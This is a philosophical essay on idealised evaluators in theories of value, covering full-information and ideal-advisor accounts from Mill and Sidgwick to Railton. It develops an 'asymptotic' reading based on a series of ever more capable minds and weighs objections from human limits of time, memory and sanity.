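# Idealised evaluators in value theory: do objections from human limits fail for more powerful minds?

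## What is an idealised evaluator, and why do theories of value appeal to one?

An idealised evaluator is a hypothetical being whose preferences or approvals, under improved conditions, determine or reveal what is good. Typically the being knows every relevant fact, imagines each outcome vividly and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Philosophers have used idealised evaluators to explain what makes something good for a particular person and what makes an action morally right. The idea has forerunners in eighteenth-century writing on moral feeling, chiefly that of David Hume and Adam Smith. By the late twentieth century it had become the most influential way of developing the view that a person's good depends on her desires. Critics object that no human mind could know, remember or feel as much as the evaluator must, and much of the later debate is about how much that matters.

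### From actual to informed desire

The simplest way to base a person's good on her desires is to count whatever she wants as good for her. Thomas Hobbes came close to this view in *Leviathan* (1651), where "good" is each man's name for the object of his own appetite. The problem is that people can want things out of ignorance. In an essay on the web forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author describe a person who wants to drink from a glass because she thinks it holds water, when it holds bleach. Satisfying her desire would poison her. The natural fix is to ask what she would want if she knew the facts, since she would then leave the glass alone. A full-information theory generalises this fix by defining a person's good as what she would want if she knew, vividly and without error, everything relevant to her options.

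A theorist could handle the bleach case without going that far, by counting only the things people want for their own sake, since the drinker wants the contents of the glass only as a means to quenching her thirst. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) gives a harder example. A man longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so his desire would still count under that rule, though it would probably change if he knew about the allergy.

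Heathwood doubts that even this case calls for idealisation. Eating the pie might be good in itself for the man but bad for him overall, because it would frustrate many of his other desires, such as not to feel sick or to go on a hike. This reply relies only on his actual desires, so it doesn't require guessing what he would want if he knew more. It works less well when the desire is missing altogether. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. A defender of actual desires can say that he will want the taste once he has it, but that already appeals to something other than what he wants now.

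*Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) traces how the requirements on an idealised evaluator grow. Each addition fixes a real shortcoming but makes the evaluator less like any actual person. Knowing the facts about the desired object seems insufficient, since a sensible choice also depends on the alternatives. The evaluator must also be able to understand the facts, which are otherwise useless to her. Even then, a person choosing between two films needs to know how each would affect her, and she can know that only if she has seen them. Finally, the evaluator must be instrumentally rational, that is, competent at fitting means to ends. The resulting evaluator has full information about every life open to the person, has experienced all of those lives, understands what she has learnt and reasons about it without fault.

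### The main versions, from Mill to Brandt

In the earliest of the well-known versions, the evaluators are ordinary people with wide experience. *Utilitarianism* (1863) holds that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that morality requires the preference. The verdict of these competent judges is final, and the majority decides when they disagree. A fool or a pig may disagree with them, but only because each knows one side of the comparison. Mill conceded that experienced people often choose badly. They take the nearer pleasure out of weakness of character, or they let their capacity for nobler feelings die from lack of exercise and can then no longer judge at all. So he had to distinguish what experienced people prefer when calm and equally open to both pleasures from what they choose under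 temptation, which is already a small step of idealisation.

Henry Sidgwick made the evaluator hypothetical in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. He observed that people want champagne that is sure to disagree with them, and want revenge when they know that reconciliation would serve them better. He thought they foresaw the bad effects without feeling them in advance, so the forecast did too little to weaken the desire. Other things people desire disappoint them when they get them. He therefore proposed that the desirable is what a person would desire, with a strength that matches its desirability, if she judged it attainable by her own action and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what attaining it would be like.

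That definition covers single objects considered apart from their consequences. Sidgwick needed a different one for a person's "good on the whole". He saw that the absence of later regret was not an adequate test, because some choices corrupt the chooser's desires and leave him contented until death with a much worse life than he might have had. He therefore defined a man's future good on the whole as what the man would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, all the consequences of all the courses open to him. This definition rests only on facts, actual or hypothetical, and requires no separate judgement of value. Sidgwick called it intelligible and admissible, but he thought it closer to common sense to say that the calm desire for one's own good has authority and carries a dictate of reason, which the definition leaves out.

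Roderick Firth introduced his ideal observer in a 1952 paper for a different purpose, to settle moral questions. On his analysis, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts and omnipercipient, meaning that it can imagine any of them with full vividness. It is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Its omniscience is restricted to non-ethical facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew the moral facts it is used to define. Ben-Moshe reports in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that Firth expected any plausible account of such an observer to be "a partial description of God".

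In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that a person's good depends on the most rational plan for her whole life. She would settle on this plan if she thought carefully, knew every relevant fact, pictured how living out each plan would feel, and worked out which of them best served her more fundamental desires. The economist John Harsanyi gave a definition in 1982 that adds a condition on mood. He defined a person's rational wants as those she would have if she had all the relevant factual information, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind well suited to rational choice.

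In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person confronts her desires with relevant information by bringing it to mind vividly and repeatedly. The rational desires are those that survive this process or arise from it. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells one of Brandt's illustrations, in which a Harvard professor is deciding whether to accept a post in Los Angeles. Brandt recommends that he ask whether he would prefer the new post after cognitive psychotherapy. Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt requires knowledge only of established facts, whereas Sidgwick and Peter Railton require perfect or full information. This makes Brandt's evaluator easier to picture as an improved version of an actual person, but it also lets the state of science limit what the evaluator can take into account.

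### Why the evaluator gives advice

All these accounts base a person's good on what she would want for herself under better conditions, and that wording has a flaw. Suppose, to use another case from the LessWrong essay, that someone wants to go to the cinema. It would be good for her to look up when the film starts. Her fully informed counterpart has no wish to look it up, because the information meant to improve her judgement already includes the start time. If a person's good is whatever she would want for herself when fully informed, then looking up the time is not part of it, which is absurd.

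Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. A theorist commits it by defining a fact about a person in terms of what would happen under some condition, when meeting that condition would change the fact. Tastes raise the same problem. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, remarked that a person might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but giving it to him now, while his palate is untrained, would not benefit him.

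Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asked the evaluator a different question. His evaluator, A+, is an actual person, A, given unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of the laws of nature and of her own constitution, circumstances and history. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were to find herself in A's actual condition and circumstances. What A+ wants for herself is irrelevant. The fully informed film-goer has no use for the timetable but would want her uninformed self to consult it, and an advisor who loves caviar may see that it would be wasted on A. The 2007 blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* presents this formulation as designed to avoid the fallacy. Murphy observes that, of the theories of Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton, only Railton's relies on second-order desires, meaning desires about what to desire.

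In Railton's example, Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often fail to notice in themselves, and that milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. He can also see how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help. Lonnie-Plus might well come to want that, if he were in Lonnie's place, he would want clear liquids. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but happens to want clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless, which Railton explains by how well each man's wants matched his interests. He summarises a person's good as, roughly, "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

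Railton acknowledged in a note that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside her own present desires when she considers A's situation. Giving people the knowledge needed to measure their interests may disturb those interests. Railton regarded this as the kind of interference that already affects ordinary surveys of preference, and thought it justified caution but not scepticism.

### Advisors, observers and what their verdicts do

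The LessWrong essay calls the theories of Sidgwick, Rawls, Harsanyi and Railton "Ideal Advisor" theories, a name it takes from Connie Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). An ideal advisor is a fully informed version of one particular person and judges what is good for that person. An ideal observer, such as Firth's, is not a version of anyone in particular and judges impartially what is right. If a dishonest business deal would be good for the woman who makes it but still wrong, her advisor could favour it while an impartial observer condemned it. An informed person may also want things that are not part of her own good, as when she knowingly chooses to sacrifice herself for someone else. Sobel notes that theories of well-being have therefore usually counted only some of a person's informed desires, and that it has proved difficult to say exactly which ones.

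The role of an evaluator's attitudes can be read in two ways, whichever kind of evaluator a theory uses. On the constitutive reading, the attitudes make a thing good or right. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, adopts this reading for moral rightness, on which actions are right because an ideal observer would favour them, and the observer does not merely detect a rightness that was already there. Sobel says the same of well-being, holding that the right sort of desire grounds a person's good. On the tracking reading, the attitudes are evidence of a value that exists independently of them, as a good doctor's opinion is evidence about a patient's health.

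Railton is harder to classify than textbook lists suggest. Sobel counts him among the philosophers who developed the full-information account, on which the preferences of the idealised person determine the value of her options. Yet Railton wrote that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie and his surroundings, not because Lonnie's idealised self would have certain wants. He compared the case to radioactive decay. A perfectly informed person might assign a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium, but she does so because that is the objective probability, and her judgement does not make it so. By that comparison, the idealised person's wants are only evidence of what is good for the actual person. What is good for him still depends heavily on his own psychology, including which tastes he has and which he could acquire. Zhuang (2025),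 in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, likewise takes Railton to hold that natural facts, independent of anyone's opinion, constitute what is good for a person.

If the evaluator's attitudes constitute value, there is no fact about what is good wherever the evaluator is impossible or has no definite view. The LessWrong essay makes the related point that a definition of value has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, while a method of finding out what is valuable can be useful without being perfectly accurate. Defenders of the constitutive reading also need a reason for preferring improved attitudes to actual ones, as David Enoch has argued.

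### What gets idealised

Humans have limited time, memory, computing power and emotional range. An idealised evaluator lacks these limits, though theories differ over which to remove.

| Capacity | What the evaluator has | What bounds a human being |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Every relevant fact about the options and their consequences | False beliefs, as about the bleach, and ignorance of remote effects |
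| Vividness | A grasp of what each outcome would be like to live through | Harms foreseen but not felt in advance, as with Sidgwick's champagne |
| Reasoning | No errors, however long the chain of steps | Too little time and computing power, and attention that a few striking features can capture |
| Memory | All the facts and experiences available together | Recall that fades, and room for only a few things in mind at once |
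| Calm | A state of mind suited to choice | Temptation, anger and the weakness of character that Mill described |
| Impartiality | Equal weight for everyone whose interests are at stake | Self-love, and biases that the person cannot see in herself |

Impartiality is mainly a requirement on the ideal observer. Ben-Moshe draws on Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined third party with no particular connection to either side of a conflict. People form this spectator by learning to see themselves as others see them. An ideal advisor may favour her own counterpart over everyone else, but Sidgwick required a similar impartiality of her across time: equal regard for every moment of the person's conscious life.

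### Two attractions

Full-information theories have kept their appeal despite many ingenious counterexamples. Loeb (1995) attributes this to two intuitions about personal value that the theories seem to respect, "one motivational and the other epistemological".

The motivational intuition, in Railton's formulation, which Heathwood quotes, is that whatever is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what he would find to some degree compelling or attractive, at least if he were rational and aware. Heathwood adds that it is hard to believe we could benefit someone by giving her things that leave her entirely unimpressed and always will. Accepting this intuition means accepting some odd results. Rawls imagined a gifted man whose aim in life is counting the blades of grass in park squares, and Heathwood sees no reason why full information must remove every such desire. Railton accepted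 the general point, saying that some people may be made so that unappetising things are essential to their flourishing. A theorist who avoids such results by requiring the evaluator to have good taste has assumed a standard of value that does not come from desire.

The epistemological intuition is that informed motives are better guides than uninformed ones. In support, Railton observes that when a person wants something and wonders whether it is good for her, she usually suspects that she knows too little or that a few salient features have carried her away. Her worry would ease if she learned that she would still want herself to want it when fully informed and reasoning without error. It would deepen if she learned the opposite, even if the desire persisted. Rosati describes a similar hope that people could judge their options well if they had enough information about all of them at once.

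These intuitions are hard to satisfy together. Information changes people, so the more the evaluator learns, the less her motives may resemble those of the person she judges for. Griffin's caviar is an example, since the person with the informed palate is, in the relevant respect, someone else. Railton tries to keep both intuitions with A+, an advisor who supplies the knowledge but whose advice must suit the actual person's constitution and circumstances. Loeb thinks no single theory can do justice to both, and rejects full-information theories partly for that reason.

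## What does it mean to read the theory as a limit that stronger minds approach?

Most objections to full-information theories start from limits of the human mind. Loeb argues that a person would need lifetimes to learn enough about the lives open to her, and that her judgements might keep changing as she learned more. The person would also forget the early lives before she reached the late ones. David Sobel suggested in 1994 that the evaluator might go mad from the difficulty of the choices, or might find ordinary people so pathetic that it wished them dead. Rosati doubts that any one mind could occupy a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in how things would look to a person from inside a religious life and each of the secular lives she might lead.

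A LessWrong commentary on Sobel's paper replies that these critics treat the evaluator as a human being. It says that the theory "appeals to asymptotes and ideals", and that a problem that defeats a human need not defeat a sufficiently powerful agent. An asymptote is a line that a curve gets ever closer to, often without reaching it. On this reading, a theory of a person's good is about the verdict that evaluators approach as their powers grow, and human failings do not count against it because humans are weak, early members of that series. LessWrong's readers would find the idea familiar, since the site's *Law-thinking* describes a view that there are ideal criteria for action and belief, which may be impossible to apply directly but still serve to judge the rough methods people use.

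Loeb anticipates this kind of reply and answers that the laws of human psychology rule such an evaluator out, so the theory depends on a supposition that could not come true. This would be a serious problem if the evaluator were impossible in the strictest sense, because on the usual account of conditionals, any claim about what would happen in a strictly impossible situation is trivially true. Both "with full information she would want the quiet life" and "with full information she would want the adventurous life" would then be true, and we could learn nothing about her good from either.

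The LessWrong commentator, a professed materialist, rejects the premise that the situations the theory describes are impossible. The commentator argues that the so-called laws of psychology describe one of the many kinds of mind that physics allows, and that a different arrangement of matter could remember more and tire less.

That rejoinder is sound but limited. Loeb's laws are about humans, and the existence of other possible minds does not show that a human could become one and still be the same person. It also does not show that a mind with every capacity in full is possible, since anything made of matter has a finite memory. Physics supports a series of ever stronger minds, at least up to some point. A defender therefore does better to state the theory in terms of that series, without relying on a perfect being at its end.

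### An exact statement

Let E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on be an endless series of evaluators who all judge on behalf of the same person, A, in her actual condition and circumstances. Each is at least as capable as the one before in every respect that the theory idealises, and their capacities grow without bound. The asymptotic reading then comes to this:

> Life x is better than life y for A if there is some number N such that every evaluator Eₙ with n ≥ N prefers x to y for A.

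The number N can vary between pairs of lives, and it can be enormous. Evaluators before N don't affect the verdict, so a theorist could delete the first million members of the series without changing any verdict. In this sense, human weakness is irrelevant to the theory. Any number of weak evaluators could also agree with one another and still be wrong.

The resulting ranking is consistent if each evaluator is. Suppose every evaluator from E₄₀ on prefers x to y, and every evaluator from E₉₀ on prefers y to z. Then every evaluator from E₉₀ on holds both preferences, and so prefers x to z. The ranking also cannot contain contradictory verdicts. If every evaluator from E₄₀ on preferred x to y, and every evaluator from E₉₀ on preferred y to x, then E₉₀ would have to prefer each to the other. But the ranking may be incomplete, because the series may never settle on a view about some pairs of lives,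 even if each evaluator has a view on every pair.

The series also has to be endless. If it had a last member, that member's preference alone would satisfy "from some point on", and A's good would depend on the tastes of the most powerful mind that happened to be possible. So if physics limits how powerful a mind can be, the defender has to include evaluators that are conceivable but physically impossible.

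Some philosophers would stop much earlier. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) distinguishes "informed" preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgement, from "ideal" ones, which they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He defends the informed version and calls the ideal version "extreme (and untenable)". But he observes that information and consistency come in degrees, which is all the series requires. Loeb gives a reason to go beyond what people can now know. If only the science of A's own day counted, what was good for her would depend implausibly on when she lived.

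### How the verdicts can behave

A numerical example shows what the definition does and does not guarantee. Suppose each evaluator scores every life by how good it would be for A. The definition uses only the resulting preferences, but scores make the pattern easier to see. In the table, every evaluator gives a quiet life 6. Evaluator n gives an adventurous life 8 − 10/n and a religious life 6 + (−1)ⁿ, which is 7 when n is even and 5 when n is odd.

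| Evaluator | Quiet life | Adventurous life | Religious life |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ | 6 | −2 | 5 |
| E₂ | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| E₅ | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| E₆ | 6 | 6.33 | 7 |
| E₁₀ | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| E₁₀₀ | 6 | 7.9 | 7 |
| E₁₀₁ | 6 | 7.9 | 5 |

Defenders have the adventurous life in mind. Weak evaluators underrate it, perhaps because much of its value lies in skills and friendships that they cannot imagine. E₅ is indifferent between it and the quiet life, and every evaluator from E₆ on prefers it, so the adventurous life is better for A. E₂ mistakenly prefers the quiet life by 6 points to 3, but a person who made the same mistake would be no objection to the theory. It also doesn't matter that no evaluator gives the adventurous life the full 8 points that its scores approach.

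The ranking of the religious life and the quiet one never settles, because even-numbered evaluators prefer the religious life by a point and odd-numbered evaluators prefer the quiet life by a point, however far the series runs. This could happen if each new discovery about the religious life reversed the effect of the last. By the definition, neither life is better for A, and they are not equally good either, because no evaluator is indifferent between them. On the constitutive reading, there is then no fact about which would be better for her. A defender might accept this and call the lives incomparable, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. That is tolerable for a few close pairs, but little of the theory would be left if most important choices turned out the same way.

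"The evaluators converge" can mean that their scores converge or that their preferences do. Suppose we change the religious life's score to 6 + (−1)ⁿ/n, so that the swings shrink. E₁₀₀₀ then prefers the religious life by a thousandth of a point, and E₁₀₀₁ prefers the quiet life by slightly less. The scores of both lives now approach 6, so a theorist who defined A's good by the limit of the scores would call the lives equal. But the preferences alternate forever, so a definition based on preferences would not settle how the lives compare.

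#### When the limit evaluator disagrees with the series

The discussion so far has not required a limit evaluator, a single being with every capacity in full. Adding one can change the verdict. Suppose the relevant facts never run out, that Eₙ knows the first n of them, and that each evaluator wants for itself to learn one more. Every evaluator in the series has this desire, however far along it is, but an all-knowing being does not, since it has nothing left to learn.

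Railton's advice formulation removes this particular discrepancy. The advice has to suit A's situation, and A's ignorance is the same whoever advises her. If a little more knowledge would do A good, E₁₀, E₁₀₀₀ and the all-knowing being can all recommend it.

But the same kind of gap can appear in advice. Suppose A can have free insurance against an endless list of dangers, none of which will ever strike. Eₙ has ruled out the first n dangers but still gives the rest some small chance of striking, so it scores A's life at 6 + 1/n with the insurance and 6 without. Every evaluator in the series therefore prefers that she take it, while the all-knowing being is indifferent because it knows the policy will never pay out.

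Here the limit evaluator seems to have the better view, since a policy that costs nothing and does nothing leaves A no better off. A defender could repair the definition by requiring that x's lead over y stay above some fixed margin, however small, from some point on. The insurance fails that test because its lead of 1/n shrinks towards zero. But the repaired definition needs more than preferences, because the evaluators' scores must share a common unit. Even then, it is logically possible for every finite advisor to place one life a full point ahead of another while an all-knowing advisor places it a full point behind.

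#### A ranking that no evaluator holds

Now suppose the lives open to A form an endless list, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, and Eₙ can compare only the first n. E₇₀₀ can compare L₃ with L₇₀₀. If its successors all agree with it, the verdict on that pair is fixed. The same goes for any other pair, since some evaluator in the series is strong enough to compare them. But E₇₀₀ cannot compare L₇₀₀ with L₇₀₁, and every other evaluator in the series also has pairs it cannot compare.

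The theory then ranks every pair of lives, although no evaluator in the series knows the whole ranking. This matters for Rosati's objection because even if no mind could survey all of A's possible lives from one standpoint, strong enough minds could still agree about each pair. A defender must still show that each comparison is possible and that strong enough minds do agree about it.

The gap disappears if the number of lives is finite. Ten lives make 45 pairs, each with its own N, and the evaluator at the largest of these numbers has reached the final verdict on every pair. If the list is endless, there may also be no best life. When each life is better than the one before, E₁₀ likes L₁₀ best, E₁₁ likes L₁₁ best, and so on. A person in this position would have no most rational plan of life of the kind Rawls had in mind.

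All this assumes that for every pair there is an evaluator able to judge it. Greater power may not be enough for that, since Rice's theorem shows that there are questions about programs that no computer, however large, can answer correctly in every case.

### Approximation without an ideal being

The difference between a series of ever stronger minds and the being at its end has a parallel in physics. In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) defines an approximation as an inexact description of a target system, and an idealisation as a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly. For example, when a body falls from rest through thin air, its speed is at first very nearly gt, the acceleration due to gravity multiplied by the time. That formula is an approximation. A physicist who then imagines a body falling in a vacuum, with a speed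 of exactly gt, has introduced an idealisation.

Norton points out that one can always discard the second system and keep the description, but the reverse step may fail. A growing colony of bacteria fits an exponential law more closely as its numbers rise. It does not follow that an infinite colony would obey the law exactly, because the equation would then reduce to infinity equals infinity.

He illustrates the possibilities with three solids and the ratio of their surface area to their volume:

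- **A capsule**, made of a cylinder of radius 1 and length a with a half-sphere on each end. The ratio is (2πa + 4π)/(πa + 4π/3), which is about 2.57 when a is 1, 2.12 when a is 10 and 2.01 when a is 100. It approaches 2. The capsule itself approaches an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is also 2.
- **A sphere** of growing radius r. The ratio is 3/r, which approaches 0. But there is no infinite sphere for this ratio to belong to. A sphere consists of the points at one distance from a centre, and no point is infinitely far from the centre.
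- **An ellipsoid**, which starts as a sphere of radius 1 and stretches in one direction only. The ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The solid approaches the same infinite cylinder as the capsule does, and the cylinder's ratio is 2.

In the theory of value, the verdict the evaluators settle on corresponds to the ratio, and the limit evaluator, an all-knowing being, corresponds to the infinite solid. The adventurous life resembles the capsule if the limit evaluator would score it at 8. The free insurance resembles the ellipsoid, because the limit evaluator lacks a preference that every evaluator in the series has.

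The growing sphere is the most useful of the three for a defender. Suppose a critic proves that no single being could know every relevant fact, or that none could have lived every life. The limit evaluator would then be as impossible as the infinite sphere, though the verdicts of finite evaluators might still settle. The proof would refute a theory that defines A's good by what the perfect being wants, but not one that defines it by the series.

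Norton's work also gives defenders a reason not to rely on the perfect being even where such a being is possible. Physicists often study a gas or a crystal as if it had infinitely many parts. Norton shows that an infinite chain of masses joined by springs can start to move without a cause and violate the conservation of energy, although every finite chain conserves it. Infinite systems can have properties that no large finite system shares, and an infinite mind might differ just as much from the minds that approach it.

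The comparison is weaker on evidence. In *Infinite Idealizations*, Norton observes that certain properties of ordinary thermal systems settle to stable values when the number of components is very large, and that one can then take the limit of the property alone. Physicists can calculate such properties for a given number of components and compare the results with real materials. Nobody can do the same for E₁₀₀₀, so the claim that its successors agree with it needs other support.

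Norton's approximations also have a target that exists independently of them. This fits the tracking reading, but on the constitutive reading there is nothing for the verdicts to come closer to.

### Quine on borrowed limits

The asymptotic reading resembles a well-known view of truth. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce was tempted to define truth as the ideal theory that inquirers would approach as a limit if they applied scientific method without end to continuing experience. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, objected that the mathematical notion of a limit depends on "nearer than", which is defined for numbers but not for theories. The numbers 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on approach 0 because each is nearer to 0 than the last, and they get as near as one likes. Quine thought that talk of a limit of theories therefore rested on a faulty analogy. *Quine and the Limit Assumption in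 Peirce's Theory of Truth* (1998) replies that Quine's own account of knowledge can be used to define "nearer than" for theories, so one must either give up that account or grant that Peirce was partly right.

The complaint has little force against the evaluators' verdicts. An evaluator comparing two lives, x and y, can only prefer x, prefer y, or be indifferent. A series of such verdicts reaches its limit when it stops changing, which requires no measure of distance. The definition of "better for A" relies only on this kind of limit.

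The claim that each evaluator is more capable than the last raises the same problem. A mind that knows more facts but has a worse memory is neither clearly stronger nor clearly weaker. The definition avoids weighing capacities against each other by requiring that none decline along the series, but it still assumes that each can grow indefinitely. This makes sense for information, since a later evaluator can know everything an earlier one knew and more. It is harder to apply to calm, which may become indifference past a certain point. Imagining things more vividly may even reduce calm, because a mind that imagines suffering more fully has more to disturb it. Some of the qualities theorists want in an evaluator may therefore have a best amount, beyond which more is not an improvement.

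Quine also objected that nothing guarantees a single ideal theory, since countless theories might be tied for best. The parallel problem for evaluators is path dependence, in which two series settle on different verdicts because they acquired the same information in a different order.

Later in the book, under the title "Limit myths", Quine himself showed how talk of ideal things can be legitimate. Textbooks of mechanics state laws for mass points, which have mass but no size, although physics allows no such objects. Taken literally, every general statement about mass points is trivially true, because there are none to make it false. Yet only some of these statements are useful to science. Quine explained this by treating a law about mass points as shorthand for a longer statement, roughly that particles of a given mass behave more nearly as the law describes the smaller they are. He took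 the model from Karl Weierstrass, the nineteenth-century mathematician who rid the calculus of infinitely small quantities. On Weierstrass's account, a speed of ten feet a second at an instant means that the average speed gets as close to ten as one likes over short enough periods around that instant. Quine called the ideal objects of mechanics a "deliberate myth", which is convenient and vivid, while the longer statement gives the literal truth.

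The asymptotic reading treats the fully informed evaluator in the same way. "A would want the adventurous life if she knew everything" becomes shorthand for "evaluators beyond a certain capacity all prefer the adventurous life for A". This deals with the worry that claims about an impossible evaluator are trivially true, because the longer statement does not mention one. It is less reassuring than Quine's own case because most of the evaluators in the series are hypothetical, whereas small particles exist and physicists can observe how they behave. The longer statement therefore still depends on claims about what minds would prefer if they existed.

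### What the reply has to show

To meet an objection, a defender must first show that the obstacle is contingent, meaning that it comes from the makeup of human minds and weakens as capacity grows. Forgetting is a plausible example. Greater capacity does not help if the obstacle lies in the task itself. If an evaluator had to experience a life as someone who knew no other while remembering a thousand others, E₁₀₀₀ would be no better placed than E₁.

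Removing the obstacle does not ensure that the verdicts settle. The evaluators who disagree about the religious life grow in power forever but never agree. It would help if there were a limit on how far later evaluators could depart from the present scores. If none of them could change either life's score by more than one point, a life that led by more than two points would stay ahead. E₂₀ scores the adventurous life at 7.5, and anyone who knew the formula could see that no later evaluator will score it lower. A defender without a formula needs some other reason to think that later changes will be small, and the later evaluators' greater power is not such a reason.

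Finally, the verdicts must bear on A's good. A series of ever stronger minds might all prefer that A spend her life maintaining their memory banks. Such minds are physically and logically possible, and they agree from the start, but their agreement is no evidence that the work would be good for her. Railton's account excludes them because his evaluator is A herself with greater powers. Every evaluator in a series must meet that requirement, however powerful it is.

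## Do objections from time, memory and sanity fail for a stronger mind?

Much of Loeb's case against full-information theories rests on how little time and memory humans have, and greater power helps most against objections of this kind. Other critics worry that what the evaluator learned might drive it mad, make it find harmless things disgusting, or convince it that the person it advises would be better off dead. These objections are harder to answer, because a stronger mind can have such reactions too.

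### Too many lives for one lifetime

Loeb estimates that a person would need lifetimes to learn about the lives open to her. If anything, that estimate is too low. If A makes one yes-or-no choice a year for forty years, and every sequence of answers leads to a different life, she has 2⁴⁰ possible lives, or about 1.1 trillion. Spending eighty years on each would take 88 trillion years, more than 6,000 times the age of the universe. A being that lived a billion times faster would take 88,000 years, and one a trillion times faster than that would take about three seconds.

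Some tasks are too large even for a much faster mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives Christopher Cherniak's example of a person checking whether just 140 logically independent beliefs are consistent. There are 2¹⁴⁰ possibilities, or about 1.4 × 10⁴², and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them. A machine 20 billion times faster would finish in a year. But each further belief doubles the work, so with another 35 beliefs the faster machine would need 34 billion years.

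This would discourage anyone who wanted to build an evaluator, but it doesn't count against the asymptotic reading, which puts no limit on how late in the series the verdict may settle. If a task is finite and speed grows without bound, some evaluator completes it, and so does every later one. Similarly, a record of a trillion lives would be finite, and an evaluator with enough memory to hold it would not forget the early lives while learning about the later ones. Whether it could appreciate each life while remembering all the others is a separate problem.

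A more powerful mind only partly answers Loeb's other worry, that a person's judgements might keep shifting as information arrived. If the facts relevant to two lives are finite in number, some evaluator knows them all, and no later evaluator can change its mind because it learns something new. A later evaluator could still change its mind if it came to feel differently about the same facts.

New information can also make a judgement worse. *Armed With Information, People Make Poor Choices, Study Finds* (University of Texas at Austin, 2010) describes an experiment by Bradley Love and Ross Otto in which 78 people chose repeatedly between two options on a computer, over 250 trials. One option gave more points immediately, but choosing the other could bring more points later, and a small cash bonus depended on performance. People who received full and accurate information about what they would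 give up in the short term went for the quick payoff. According to Love, people fully appreciate a long-term option only by choosing it repeatedly and starting to feel the benefits.

A defender can answer that these people had accurate figures for the costs but not for the returns, and that a mind with both would have done the sum. That seems right, and it makes the result a case of too little information. Still, it shows that an evaluator who knows more can judge worse than one who knows less, so a series of evaluators may get worse before it gets better. The result is also easy to interpret because the researchers could judge the choices by total points. Nobody keeps such a total for a person's life, so when an evaluator changes its mind about A, it may be hard to tell whether the evaluator has learnt something or made a mistake.

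The objections from time and storage therefore fail against the asymptotic reading, provided each comparison is a finite task. Loeb would say that this creates another problem for the theory, because an evaluator that has lived a trillion lives may no longer want the kinds of things that A could want.

### Madness, and the evaluator who stays sane

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel thought the most plausible way for the evaluator to become fully informed was to live each of A's possible lives in turn, with its memory wiped after each one, and recover all the memories at the end. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, crazy88 and a co-author explain the objection that this might drive the evaluator insane and leave it unfit to advise anyone. A reader made the familiar charge of anthropomorphism in the essay's comments.

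The charge is fair for one kind of madness, in which a mind breaks down under a load and contradicts itself, loses track of what is real, or prefers x to y in the morning and y to x at night. How much load a mind can take before this happens depends on how it is built. This kind of breakdown is also fairly easy to define without deciding what is good for A, since its signs are false beliefs and inconsistent preferences.

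Other kinds of madness look more like a response to what the evaluator has learnt. Over a trillion lives, it will have buried many children. A human who remembered all those deaths at once might despair so deeply that nothing seemed worth doing. A defender can stipulate that the evaluator stays sane, and theorists who already grant it perfect memory and flawless reasoning may think this a small addition. But crazy88 and the co-author point out that perhaps any being similar enough to A to set the standard for her good would go mad, and if so, requiring sanity leaves no suitable evaluator.

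Suppose E₁₀₀₀ remembers all the deaths and remains calm. It may be calm because it is strong enough to feel each death fully and still think clearly. But it may also be calm because one more death no longer means much to it, and then it is a poor judge of how much A's children matter to her. Sobel thought this problem was general. In a passage Murphy quotes, he argued that the limitations a theorist idealises away help shape people's capacity to value things. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes a related intuition behind desire-based theories, that the ends used to judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own.

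Even if each evaluator in the series closely resembles the one before it, the small differences add up, and E₁₀₀₀ may have little in common with A.

A defender can reply that nurses who work with dying patients often learn to stay steady without caring less, and their friends still see them as the same people. If steadiness can grow while a person's attachments stay intact, a sane E₁₀₀₀ might still be recognisably A. Nobody has shown that this can continue through a trillion lives, but Sobel hasn't ruled it out. He argues only that the evaluator might go mad, and the reply about resemblance also depends on a "perhaps". The possibility of madness therefore doesn't refute the theory, but the defender now has to explain which of A's feelings the evaluator must keep, and a measure of mental power doesn't settle that.

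### Facts that disgust or corrupt

Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), raised the problem that vivid awareness of the facts can disgust or corrupt a person even without a breakdown. A diner who pictured what was going on in his companions' digestive systems might lose all wish to eat with them, even though he had made no mistake about digestion and still liked them. Similarly, an official might stay honest partly because he never dwells on what a bribe would buy.

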